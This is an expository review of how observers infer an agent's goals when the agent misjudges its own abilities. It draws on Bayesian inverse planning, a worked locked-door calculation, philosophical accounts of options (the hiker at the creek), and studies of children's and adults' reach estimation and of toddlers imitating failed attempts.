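# Agents That Think They Can Do What They Cannot, and How an Observer Should Interpret Them

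## How an observer infers goals, and where false beliefs about action enter

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. People do it all day, usually without noticing, and software now does it to predict where a pedestrian will walk, help a person steer a remote robot arm, or learn a task from a demonstration. Researchers call the one who acts the agent, and the person or program trying to interpret the actions the observer.

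Observers generally assume that an agent acts sensibly. Somebody who walks towards the kitchen probably wants something in the kitchen. This assumption works less well when the agent is wrong about what its actions will achieve. Suppose a visitor pushes on a locked door to get to the other side. An observer who assumes the visitor knows about the lock has to explain the pushing in some other way, and may infer a goal the visitor does not have. The visitor has a false belief about ability, which is a belief that an action will do something it cannot do in the actual situation. The standard model of goal inference does not include such beliefs. Describing that model first makes it easier to see where they could be added.

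### Planning and choosing

Most of the work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of choices. An MDP has four parts. The states are the possible situations, and the actions are what the agent can try. The transition function, or dynamics, written T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function gives each step a number for how much the agent wants it, which is negative if the agent wants to avoid it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

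Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) use golf as one of their illustrations in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position. An action is a choice of club and shot. The dynamics describe the uncertainty about where the ball will end up, which is greater for difficult shots. Each stroke has a cost of 1.

To plan in an MDP is to find out how good each action is once its consequences count too. Let V(s) stand for the best total reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards. The value of an action is then the reward for the step itself plus the expected value of wherever the step leads:

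Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

An ideal planner would always take the action with the highest Q. Real agents are less tidy, and an observer whose model had no room for error would be helpless at the first odd step. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summed over all available actions a′.

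The inverse temperature, β, sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the agent chooses the best one almost always. With β = 1 and two options, the agent picks the better option 73% of the time if that option is worth one unit more, and 88% of the time if it is worth two units more. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple version in which an action's value is −1 plus the value of continuing from the next state. The value of a wrong step therefore also accounts for the steps needed to turn back.

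*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a system for inferring goals from verbal descriptions, uses the same rule and describes it as a common choice, but one that accounts only for non-systematic deviations from the optimum. That limit matters here because someone who misunderstands how a door works errs in the same direction each time, as a result of the misunderstanding.

### From actions back to goals

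Bayesian inverse planning runs this model in reverse. The observer asks of each candidate goal how likely a planner with that goal would have been to act as the agent did, and weighs the answer by how plausible the goal was beforehand:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

∝ means "proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every goal, then scales the results to add up to 1. P(goal) is the prior. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, which is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the individual choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same idea but infers a whole reward function instead of picking a goal from a list.

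Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared this calculation with human judgement. In their first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. The experimenters told them that each dot was an intelligent alien that could pass through gaps in walls but not through the walls themselves. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings took account of routes the alien had not used. In one pair of displays, the alien walked round a wall on a path that suited goals A and B about equally. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, viewers gave B a lower probability early on, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. In a third experiment, people predicted which of two paths an alien would take from a new starting point, and the best version of the model correlated with their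 answers at 0.96.

No single version did best throughout. One allowed only a single fixed goal and could explain a strange path only as noise, that is, by a low β. Another let the agent change its goal along the way, and did best in the first two experiments. A third let the agent visit an intermediate point on the way to its goal, and did best in the path-prediction task. None of these versions can explain a strange path by the agent's being wrong about the maze, because all of them equate the agent's beliefs with the actual maze. Baker and colleagues list among their assumptions that "the agent's actions yield the intended state transitions", and recommend that future research test it. Their own results cannot test it, since the displays showed aliens that moved without mishap through mazes they knew.

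### Wrong about the situation, or wrong about the action

An agent can be wrong about the current state of the world or about what its actions do, and researchers studied the first kind of mistake in detail before they got far with the second. The best-known experiments on the first kind are in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). In one scenario, a student leaves his office to find lunch and can see a Korean food truck in the near parking spot. He walks past it and round the building to the far spot, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected a Mexican truck in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appeared in the scene.

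To reproduce the inference, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues replaced the MDP with a partially observable one (a POMDP), in which the agent does not see the whole state. The agent assigns a probability to each possible arrangement of trucks and updates these probabilities as new places come into view. The observer infers a joint posterior over the agent's beliefs and desires, based on how likely each combination was to produce the walk. Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with the judgements of 16 participants at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

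A comparison model in which the agent always knows where the trucks are did much worse. Its correlation for beliefs was about zero because it cannot represent false beliefs. Its correlation for desires also fell, to 0.72, so an observer who leaves out false beliefs gets desires wrong too. A simple rule based on the direction of movement came close to the full model on beliefs (0.77) but reached only 0.62 on desires, and its ten weights had to come from the human ratings.

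Later models keep this structure. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) defines a joint posterior over goals and beliefs, then assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly. The agent's belief then matches the state, so the observer has to infer only the goal and the state. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) keeps beliefs separate from the state and makes the calculation manageable by limiting which beliefs are possible. It divides probability into a fixed number of equal portions and lists every way to distribute them over the possible states. Three portions over three states, for example, give ten candidate beliefs. In the version used in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), the agent chooses its action based on the state it believes it is in,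 while the world changes according to the state it is actually in.

In all of these cases, the agent may be wrong about where things are, but it knows what walking does. The student is mistaken about the trucks, but he does not expect to walk through the building. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues discarded any combination of path and map as invalid if the path crossed an obstacle.

A false belief about dynamics is an error in the agent's internal transition function. A player who hits the tennis ball into the net, or a driver who skids on an icy road, may have chosen well by the rules as they understood them. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine therefore use one transition function for the user's internal model and another for the real world, and assume that the user's actions are near-optimal under the internal one. They point out that IRL methods that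 treat the two as the same learn the wrong reward function from such a user. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), which infers an agent's internal model from the way it forages, adds that the model can be wrong in its parameters or its structure. An animal may have the wrong rate for a food source, or may hold a superstition that two independent sources rise and fall together.

Whether some mistakes count as false beliefs about the state or about the dynamics depends on how the situation is described. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal beyond it. Their state records the agent's two coordinates, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. Under this description, an agent that walks into the door without the key may think the door is already open, which is a false belief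 about the state. Or it may know the door is shut and think that walking into it will open it, which is a false belief about the dynamics. The step looks the same either way. Looking at the door would correct the first belief but not the second, because it doesn't show what a push would do.

### The impossible action and the joint posterior

This notation represents an impossible action as one that leaves the state unchanged. Pushing a locked door in state s, for example, has the true dynamics T(s | s, push) = 1. An agent that expects the door to open plans with the believed dynamics D instead, in which D(door open | s, push) = 1. Its false belief about its ability is the difference between T and D for pushing in state s.

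An observer can learn from the push only if the observer's model includes it among the actions the agent could have chosen. Many models leave such actions out. The aliens of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum could move in eight directions or stand still, "except when these actions are blocked by obstacles". This simplification is harmless when the agent knows the maze, but the inference fails when an agent that doesn't know it tries a blocked move. The Boltzmann formula assigns probability only to available actions, so a blocked action has probability zero under every goal. Because the likelihood is a product, that one zero makes the likelihood of every goal zero, and the posterior is undefined. An observer who records only changes of position avoids the zero but loses the evidence, because a failed push looks like standing still. The grid world of Okcu and colleagues avoids both problems because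 all four moves are available in every square, and a move towards a wall or a locked door leaves the agent where it is.

With attempts included, the observer can infer the goal and the believed dynamics together:

P(goal, D | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, D) × P(goal) × P(D).

For each pair of a goal and a candidate D, the observer computes the action values Q as before, but with D in place of the true T. The Boltzmann rule turns these values into choice probabilities, and the observer multiplies the probabilities of the actions the agent took in the states it actually visited. The full product also contains a factor T(s′ | s, a) for each transition. These factors depend on neither the goal nor D, so if the observer can see the states, they are the same for every pair and drop out. The true dynamics still matter because they determine the state from which the agent makes its next choice. For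 example, an agent that planned to walk through an open doorway but met a closed door is still in the same square and has to choose again from there.

Writing the prior as P(goal) × P(D) assumes that what the agent wants does not affect what it thinks is possible, which leaves out wishful thinking. Using a single D for the whole sequence also assumes that the agent does not learn from its failures. Reddy and colleagues defend an equivalent of this second assumption, but only for people who have had some practice with a system and still find it unintuitive.

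The observer also needs a short list of candidates for D. The grid world with the key has 142 valid states and four actions, so it has 568 state-action pairs. If the agent could believe that each pair leads with certainty to any one of the 142 states, there would be 142^568 possible believed dynamics. That is too many to enumerate, and most would be absurd. Even with a sensible list, more than one combination of goal and belief may fit everything the agent does.

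### A locked door, with numbers

A small example shows how much depends on whether the observer allows for false beliefs. An agent stands in a corridor with a locked door two steps to its left. Goal A lies behind the door. If the door opened, the agent could reach A in four actions: two steps, a push, and a step through. Because the door is locked, the agent has to take an eight-step detour that begins to the right. Goal B is a bench right at the door, where the agent can stop at no further cost. Every step or push costs 1, and β is 1. The observer initially considers A and B equally likely and assigns a probability of 0.2 to the agent wrongly believing that the door will open.

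The agent goes left, goes left again, and pushes the door. Nothing happens.

To keep the arithmetic short, the observer compares two options at each point: left or right in the corridor, then the push or its best alternative. The table gives the total remaining cost of each option as the agent would calculate it.

| Goal and belief | First choice: left / right | Second choice: left / right | At the door: push / best alternative | Probability of left, left, push |
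|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, thinks the door opens | 4 / 6 | 3 / 5 | 2 / 4 | 0.6833 |
| A, knows it is locked | 10 / 8 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 10 | 0.0038 |
| B, either belief | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 0 | 0.2086 |

For an agent that wants A and trusts the door, the entry for starting to the right is 6, because after one step out it would do best to take one step back and then the four steps. For an agent that wants A and knows about the lock, the entry for starting to the left is 10, because it has to step back before beginning the eight-step detour. At the door, the best alternative for an agent that wants A is to turn back to the right, while an agent that wants B has arrived and would do best to stop.

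The last column follows from the differences. An option better by 2 has a probability of 0.881, one worse by 2 has 0.119, and one worse by 1 has 0.269. The first row is therefore 0.881 × 0.881 × 0.881, the second 0.119 × 0.119 × 0.269, and the third 0.881 × 0.881 × 0.269.

An observer who excludes false beliefs uses only the second row for goal A. The probability of A is then 0.0038 / (0.0038 + 0.2086), or about 0.02, so this observer is almost certain that the agent wanted the bench. An observer who allows for the false belief averages the first two rows, weighted by their priors, which gives 0.2 × 0.6833 + 0.8 × 0.0038 = 0.1397. The probability of A is then 0.1397 / (0.1397 + 0.2086), or about 0.40.

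More than half of the final disagreement over A comes from the push. After the two steps to the left, the probability of A is 0.02 for the observer who excludes false beliefs and 0.18 for the one who allows them. An agent that knows about the lock would waste one unit by pushing, whether it wanted A or B, so the push does not change the first observer's estimate. For the observer who allows false beliefs, the push is strong evidence for A and raises its probability from 0.18 to 0.40.

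The same calculation raises the probability that the agent thinks the door opens from 0.20 to 0.51, which is an average over two very different cases. If the agent wants A, it almost certainly misjudged the door (0.98). If it wants B, the observer has learned nothing about its view of the door, and the probability stays at 0.20. The agent's likely belief now depends on its goal, and an observer who reported only a separate best guess for each would lose that information.

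The 0.40 probability of A depends heavily on the prior for the false belief. With a prior of 0.05 it would be 0.15, and the two goals become equally likely at a prior of about 0.30. The gap between the observers widens when the agent is more reliable. At β = 3, the observer who allows false beliefs puts A at 0.81, while the one who excludes them puts it at about six in a million, because that observer can explain the behavior only as noise, which is rare in a reliable agent. A second push would raise the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.68, provided that the first failure had not changed the agent's belief about the door. An agent that learns from one failure would no longer have that reason to push again.

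The table also includes only false belief and random noise as explanations for a push that achieves nothing. Agents may instead confuse their goals, fail to think far enough ahead, or do something other than what they had decided on. Okcu and colleagues describe three decisions in a grid world in which a language model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported that direction as blocked when asked. They asked in a separate query, so the answer may not reflect what governed the move. But an observer who saw only the move and considered only the table's two explanations could easily have concluded that the model had a false belief, which its own report contradicts.

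## The hiker at the stream: what counts as an option for someone who misjudges her abilities

The calculation with the locked door began from a list of actions: go left, go right, push. Philosophers who study rational choice ask what belongs on such a list, and the question is hard to answer for an agent who is wrong about her own abilities. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, uses the example of a hiker called Jane who comes to a raging creek, mid-thigh deep. She could ford it (that is, get all the way across), look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. Fording would be best because she could carry on without a detour.

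Hedden varies what the hiker can do and what she believes. At the start, Jane can ford the creek but seriously doubts that she can. Her double, Twin Jane, has the same beliefs and desires but cannot ford her own creek. Later in the argument, both believe they can get across, and Twin Jane is wrong.

Hedden asks what each hiker ought to do, in a sense of "ought" that depends on her beliefs. If someone gives a friend with a headache pills that she justifiably believes are painkillers, she has done what she ought to do in this sense, even if the pills are rat poison. Hedden uses this "subjective ought" to guide people, to judge them, and to predict what a rational person will do, which is the use that matters to an observer.

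The usual way to rank options is by expected utility, which adds up the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) U(O), summed over all outcomes O.

This formula can score any proposition. The proposition that somebody cured cancer two weeks ago would score very highly, but nobody ought to bring it about now, because nobody can. The formula therefore needs to be restricted to a list of options.

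### Is fording on the list?

The table shows how four accounts of options treat three hikers.

| Options are ... | Can ford, but doubts it | Can ford, and knows it | Cannot ford, but believes she can |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts she can perform | fording is an option | fording is an option | fording is not an option |
| acts she believes she can perform | not an option | an option | an option |
| acts she knows she can perform | not an option | an option | not an option |
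| decisions she can make | deciding to ford is an option | deciding to ford is an option | deciding to ford is an option |

Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis held versions of the view that an agent's options are the acts she can in fact perform. This view gives the wrong result for the Jane who can ford the creek but doubts that she can. The formula evaluates fording by how good things will be given that she fords the creek, which includes reaching the other side. The probability that the current carries her off is then zero, so the outcome she fears drops out of the sum and fording comes out best. Hedden objects that nobody would call her irrational for staying out of the water, or expect her to go in. The view also gives the wrong prediction for the confident Twin Jane, who can't ford the creek. Fording is not one of her options, so she ought to turn back, and an observer using this account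 would expect her to head home just as she is stepping into the creek.

Suppose instead that Twin Jane's options are the acts she believes she can perform. She then ought to ford the creek, which she cannot do. Hedden rejects this because he holds that a person ought to do only what she can do. As a prediction it is half right, since she will start to ford the creek but will not reach the other bank. The earlier problem also remains when an agent believes she can do something but is not certain. *Options Must Be External* (Koon 2020) describes an agent who can walk a tightrope across a canyon and believes she can, but is not certain of it. If walking the rope is one of her options, she may be open to blame for staying off it, even though the risk makes staying off reasonable.

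If a hiker's options are only the acts she knows she can perform, fording the stream is an option for a Jane who is confident and right, but not for Twin Jane. Yet the two hikers have exactly the same beliefs and desires, and nothing in Twin Jane's mind could show her that she has fewer options. Hedden concludes that a theory of options must meet three conditions: the agent can perform each of her options, she believes she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

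Hedden's solution is to list decisions as options instead of acts. Twin Jane can decide to ford the creek even though she cannot ford it. Hedden illustrates the idea with Michael Bratman's view that people can decide to do anything unless they believe the decision would be ineffective, though he doesn't commit himself to a theory of which decisions a person can make. On Bratman's view, an agent's options depend only on what she believes. The expected utility of deciding to ford now includes the outcome in which she decides, wades in and fails. The Jane who doubts herself thinks that outcome is likely, while the confident Twin Jane thinks it very unlikely, so an observer would correctly expect Jane to stay out and Twin Jane to go in.

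Making a decision can have consequences separate from those of carrying it out, and philosophers disagree about whether these should count. Hedden imagines someone who would rather stay home from church but believes that God punishes people who decide to stay away and spares those who sleep through the alarm. He thinks the punishment should count against deciding to stay home. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, had taken such effects as a reason not to evaluate decisions at all. His deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife, while his actually running might excite her, and he does not see why her anger at the decision should bear on whether to run. Hedden's approach seems better for predicting behaviour, because a person who dreads the consequences of deciding has a reason not to decide, whatever the merits of the act.

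### Allowing for failure

Pollock himself argues against the assumption, which he calls action omnipotence, that an agent can infallibly perform any act she chooses. Suppose an agent would enjoy a film more than a book at home, but she can reach the cinema only by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The expected value of going to the film is calculated on the assumption that she goes, so the chance of a strike doesn't affect it. Analysts usually avoid this problem by evaluating the attempt to go instead.

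A numerical version of the creek example shows why the attempt is the right thing to evaluate. Suppose carrying on after fording is worth 10, crossing upstream 6, turning back 0, and losing her footing in the current −20. Suppose also that the upstream route is certain to work. An agent who assumes she is omnipotent compares 10 with 6 and wades in. Jane thinks she has only a 0.8 chance of getting across. Multiplying 10 by 0.8 gives 8, which still favours fording, but this gives failure a value of 0. Pollock rejects this method because many of an act's bad effects occur even when it fails, as when someone strains his back on a boulder that will not move. The value of trying to ford is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so Jane should go upstream. Twin Jane puts her chance at 0.95, which makes trying worth 8.5, so she wades in. Trying to ford and going upstream are equally good when the chance of getting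 across is about 0.87.

Pollock adds that people cannot always even try. If someone burns a wooden block in front of you and then asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. He therefore also takes account of the chance that the agent will be able to try when the time comes:

expected utility of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that she can try A)].

EV stands for expected value. The subtraction removes whatever she would get anyway. In Pollock's example, you receive $10 no matter what. Act A would bring $10 more, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Act B would certainly bring $1 more. Without the subtraction, A scores 0.5 × 20 = 10 and B scores 11, although A is clearly better. With it, A scores 5 and B scores 1. Pollock proves that ranking acts this way is equivalent to ranking policies of the form "try A if you can try it"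 by their ordinary expected value.

The result also depends on which probabilities go into the formula. Pollock leaves this open in the main argument, but in a note he favours roughly the objective probability given the agent's justified beliefs. If Twin Jane's 0.95 comes from bravado, her justified beliefs might support only 0.6, and trying would then be worth −2. According to the formula, she should then go upstream. That may be good advice, but it is a bad prediction because she will act on her own 0.95. An observer trying to infer what she wants also needs to use 0.95, even if her reasons for it are poor.

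### Moving the mistake out of the list

Koon argues that Hedden's three conditions cannot all hold. For any person, there could be someone in the same state of mind whom an unseen bus will kill in the next instant. That duplicate has no time even to make a decision. If options require ability, the duplicate has none, and if people in the same state of mind always have the same options, then nobody has any. Koon keeps the ability condition and gives up the idea that a person's state of mind determines her options.

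Hedden considered a related case, in which a demon would strike a person down if she were about to make a certain decision. He replied that the demands of rationality do not apply to someone in that position. Koon answers by imagining a guardian angel who would step in only if he were about to throw himself into a woodchipper. If he spends his savings on lottery tickets instead of investing them, he is still being foolish, and the angel does not excuse him. Hedden later limited his exemption to demons that block the choice that looks best to the agent. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp who would block the sensible investment, and points out that jumping into the woodchipper would still be irrational.

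Koon thinks the creek example doesn't need the comparison with Jane, because Twin Jane's false belief is enough to create the problem. If fording is not among her options, the theory predicts that she will go home, "when we should instead expect her to try to ford the creek and fail". No theory that limits options to real abilities can avoid such errors completely, since nobody has infallible knowledge of what she is about to be able to do. The errors are rarer, though, when the options are small. Koon's own list consists of combinations of the smallest movements of body and mind that a person consciously controls, so it includes moving a leg forward but not reaching the far bank. Twin Jane is right that she can move her leg, but she is wrong about where the movement will take her. The drawback is an enormous number of options, because every slight difference in posture makes a new one.

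In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) doubts that treating options as decisions solves the problem either. A marksman adjusting his aim to the wind in effect chooses among thousands of joint positions. "Deciding to hit the target" fits too many of these positions to specify his choice, and he could not name the exact one. People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to make a particular decision.

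Schwarz takes his alternative from robotics. A robot's decision module sends a motor command that usually moves it to the left, but a slippery floor or a glass wall may stop it. If the robot thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it will be stopped, "moving left" is the wrong description of its option because it implies that the command will succeed. Schwarz instead gives each command a label that describes nothing about the world. The robot assigns probabilities to the command's possible results, such as 0.8 for moving left and 0.2 for staying put, and revises them with experience. Schwarz proposes the same structure for people, with the inner states that set off behaviour replacing motor commands.

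This account is the most useful of the four for an observer. Twin Jane has the same option as Jane, which is whatever inner state starts her wading. Twin Jane's false belief is a wrong probability for what happens next, which is what the believed dynamics D represent in the locked-door example.

Demons are still a problem here. Schwarz restricts decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, and admits that this sets aside possible counterexamples. He also worries about someone who merely suspects that a demon will strike her down before she can decide to turn left. If she decides to turn left, no demon can have stopped her, so the danger has probability zero given that decision and drops out of the calculation. Jane's fear of the current dropped out in the same way when we treated fording the stream as her option.

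Labels without content are hard to use in conversation, and ordinary descriptions usually work if they don't presuppose success. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz discusses a doctor, Jill, who rightly prefers drug A for her patient but doesn't know that someone has replaced the contents of the package with a lethal drug. Schwarz would say that Jill ought to give the drug in the packaging of drug A, not that she ought to give drug A, which she cannot do. An observer at the creek can likewise record that the hiker waded in and leave open whether she could have crossed.

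### Trying at long odds

Twin Jane wades in because she thinks she will succeed, but people also attempt things they expect to fail at. Pollock gives the example of a choice between $10 for wiggling the left index finger in ten minutes' time and $100 for wiggling the right one, which is currently paralysed. If the left finger is certain to work, trying the right one is the better choice whenever its chance of recovering in time is above 0.1. Someone who puts that chance at 0.15 will try it, although she thinks she will probably get nothing. She may be right about her chances, so her failure need not reveal a false belief about her ability.

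Higher stakes have the same effect at the creek. Suppose a child is in danger on the far bank, so that getting across is worth 1,000, while going upstream would take too long and is worth nothing. Losing her footing is still worth −20. Wading in is now the best choice at any probability of success above about 0.02. On the ordinary hike, she would wade in only if she put that probability above 0.87. An observer who doesn't know about the child could easily mistake a desperate hiker for an overconfident one.

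Philosophers disagree about whether such a person can decide to ford the creek or only to try. Bratman holds that she cannot decide to do something if she believes that deciding will not lead her to do it. Hedden contrasts this with Elizabeth Anscombe's view that a prisoner can decide not to betray his comrades even though he knows he will crack under torture. On either view, a person cannot try to do what she believes is impossible. In Pollock's example, someone who wrongly thinks a block has burnt cannot try to paint it, but someone who doesn't know that it has burnt can try, by throwing a switch for paint sprayers that she believes are aimed at it. An attempt therefore shows that the agent does not consider success impossible, but not that she expects it.

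A hiker's precautions can reveal more about how likely she thinks she is to succeed than her attempt does. Suppose she can tie herself to a tree with a rope. This takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1 and reduces the loss from a fall from 20 to 10, without changing her chance of getting across. The rope is worth using only if she thinks her chance of falling is above 0.1. Twin Jane, who puts that chance at 0.05, would not use it, but a rescuer who gives herself one chance in twenty of getting across would.

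## The failed reach: how infants, children and adults read it

Twin Jane's overconfidence at the creek was an assumption of the example. Psychologists who study reaching can measure this kind of error by comparing how far a person can reach with how far she says she can. The difference, in centimetres, is the error in her belief about her ability. In other experiments, children are the observers and watch an adult try to do something and fail.

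### How far people think they can reach

In *Reachability and the sense of embodiment in amputees using prostheses*, healthy adults sat at a table and said whether they could reach targets at 25 distances, from 9.6 cm short of each person's maximum reach to 9.6 cm beyond it. Their true maximum averaged 70.0 cm, but their answers implied 72.5 cm. The average participant would therefore wrongly expect to be able to grasp a cup at 71 cm. In the notation used for the locked door, her reach leaves the cup where it is under the true dynamics T, but puts it in her hand under the believed dynamics D.

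Plumert (1995), in *Relations Between Children's Overestimation of Their Physical Abilities and Accident Proneness*, reports a 1989 finding by Carello and colleagues that adults overestimate their reach in a variety of postures. Weast and Proffitt (2018), in *Can I reach that?*, put the usual error at about 10%, but found an error of about 2% when they measured it through action. Their participants looked at a target, closed their eyes, and touched the place where it had been, or pointed to it if it was out of reach. An observer who relied on what people say about their reach would therefore expect more failed attempts than people make. Actions can also be well off, though. In *Reaching measures and feedback effects in auditory peripersonal space*, people in the dark reached for sounds up to 17% beyond their maximum reach.

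Rochat and Wraga (1997), in *An Account of the Systematic Error in Judging What Is Reachable*, attribute the overestimate to people imagining that they can lean and stretch with the whole body, as they do in everyday life, whereas the standard test restricts the trunk. Six experiments with still and moving objects supported this account. *Perceiving What Is Reachable Depends on Motor Representations* reports that the error becomes significantly smaller when people may use the torso as well as the arm. If Rochat and Wraga are right, the participants' beliefs about their reach suit ordinary reaching and become false when an experimenter restrains them in a chair. An observer who had watched them only in the laboratory would therefore expect them to make too many mistakes at home.

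An observer's prior for overconfidence should depend on who is acting and what the task is, because some people underestimate what they can do. *In the Elderly, Failure to Update Internal Models Leads to Over-Optimistic Predictions* found that older adults overestimated the height of a bar they could step over by 10 cm on average, while younger adults underestimated the height they could manage. The children in *Gap-crossing behavior in a standardized and a nonstandardized jumping stone configuration* accurately judged how far they could step but underestimated how far they could jump.

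### Children who think they can

Plumert tested 20 six-year-olds, 20 eight-year-olds and 20 adults on four tasks: taking a toy off a high shelf, reaching for a toy duck from a squat, stepping across two sticks, and sidling under a bar. She first measured each person's limit, then set each task 13% below it, at it, 8% above it and 13% above it. For a child who can reach 23 inches, 8% above the limit is about 25 inches, or half a hand's length too far.

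Before trying each task, participants said whether they could do it. Both groups of children were nearly always right about tasks within their ability, but they wrongly said they could do about half of the tasks beyond it. Adults made this mistake mainly on tasks 8% beyond their ability.

The limit was not sharp. At the level that was supposed to match their maximum, participants completed only 2.85 of the four tasks on average, and Plumert left the mismatched tasks out of the scores. Participants were also slower to answer about tasks beyond their ability than about easy ones, which suggests some doubt, though the average times mix right and wrong answers. It would be more realistic for an observer to let D give a probability of success that falls with distance than to have D switch from "can" to "can't" at one point.

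A yes does not reveal that probability directly, because Plumert ran the test as a game. A success earned a point, a failure lost one, and declining left the score unchanged. If a child gives herself a chance p of success, saying yes earns her p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so she should say yes whenever p is above 0.5. If she also enjoys trying as much as she would enjoy half a point, she should say yes whenever p is above 0.25. Plumert acknowledges that the children wanted to win points and try the activities, that they could do neither without saying yes, and that failing did not hurt. Some of the apparent overestimates may have been attempts that the children knew were unlikely to succeed, like that of the hiker who wades in to save a child.

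In a second experiment, 24 six-year-olds and 24 eight-year-olds first practised on tasks set either 10% below or 10% above their limits. Six-year-olds still said they could do about half of the tasks beyond them. Eight-year-olds now judged tasks at the 13% level more accurately than those at the 8% level, whether they had practised on possible or impossible versions. The observer's simplifying assumption that an agent's believed dynamics stay the same therefore seems safer for a six-year-old than for an eight-year-old.

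Plumert also asked parents how many accidents their children had had that needed medical attention. Six-year-olds who were worse at judging tasks beyond their ability had had more accidents. The correlation between accuracy and accidents was −0.44 in the first experiment and −0.48 in the second. Among eight-year-olds it was close to zero (0.10 and −0.02). This suggests that the game measured a lasting difference between the younger children, but that difference need not be a false belief. A child who likes taking risks would also say yes to more tasks and get hurt more often.

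The same doubt applies to younger children. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* describes earlier studies in which children of 17 to 30 months seriously tried to climb into a toy car or put on dolls' clothes, and others in which children as old as seven tried to reach through openings too small for their hands. It leaves open whether such children overestimate themselves or just mind failure less. Ishak, Franchak and Adolph (2014) compared the openings people tried to reach through with those their hands could fit through, and found that children from 16 months to five years made less accurate decisions than older participants. This shows that young children often choose badly, but not which of the two explanations is correct.

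Plumert mentions a study by McKenzie and colleagues in which many infants leaned so far towards objects well out of reach that they had to be caught before they fell out of their seats. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* suggests that infants who reach for a distant object with a caregiver nearby may perceive the object as reachable. This is a reasonable expectation if the caregiver usually hands things over, because reaching then gets the infant the object even though their arm is too short.

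### Judging somebody else's reach

To recognise that another person has overestimated her abilities, an observer has to know roughly what she can do. Rochat (1995), in *Perceived Reachability for Self and for Others by 3-Year-Old to 5-Year-Old Children and Adults*, asked three-, four- and five-year-olds and adults whether an object was within their own reach or within the experimenter's. All the age groups distinguished their own reach from the experimenter's, and the children judged that the adult experimenter could reach farther than they could. According to *Relating spatial perspective taking to the perception of other's affordances*, Rochat's participants also took into account that the other person could reach higher on tiptoe.

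Adults respond to what others can reach even when nobody asks them about it. *Ready Both to Your and to My Hands* (Costantini, Committeri and Sinigaglia, 2011) studied how the position of an object with a handle affects people's responses to it. The effect appeared when the object was within reach of either the participant or a virtual figure.

Both experiments concern what the other person can do (the true dynamics for her body), not what she believes she can do. An observer who misjudges her ability may also misjudge her beliefs about it. The children and adults Rochat tested both underestimated how far the experimenter could reach when the object lay in the horizontal plane. Suppose a woman can reach 70 cm, but an onlooker thinks she can reach only 67 cm. When she reaches for a cup at 69 cm, the onlooker may wrongly conclude that she has overestimated herself.

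### Finishing what an adult failed to do

The best-known experiment on failed attempts is Meltzoff's *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995). He tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects made for the experiment, so none of the children had seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. Another was a box with a recessed button, which the experimenter pressed with a stick.

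Ten children watched the experimenter succeed with each object. Another ten watched him fail three times: his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then above it. He didn't speak about the task or show disappointment. A third group saw him handle the objects without attempting the target actions, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

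| What the children had seen | Target actions completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The action succeeding | 3.8 |
| Three failed attempts | 4.0 |
| The experimenter handling the object | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 1.2 |

Children who had never seen the dumbbell come apart pulled it apart as readily as those who had. They didn't seem to find the action by trial and error, since they took about five seconds on average after first touching the object. Children could also copy pointless movements. Nine of the ten who watched the experimenter merely handle the objects copied at least one of his actions, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards.

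A second experiment tested whether the movements alone suggested the goal. Thirty children watched a person's hands slip off the dumbbell, and 30 watched mechanical pincers make much the same movements. Of the children who watched the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the pincers. Both groups paid close attention, so boredom does not explain the difference.

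These toddlers inferred a goal that they had not seen anyone reach. They could do this without thinking that the experimenter was wrong about anything. The dumbbell could be pulled apart and the button worked, so his apparent beliefs about the objects were true, and his failures looked like execution errors. Meltzoff says that children could understand such intentions without understanding beliefs. He leaves open whether the toddlers attributed an intention to the experimenter's mind or only a goal to his action.

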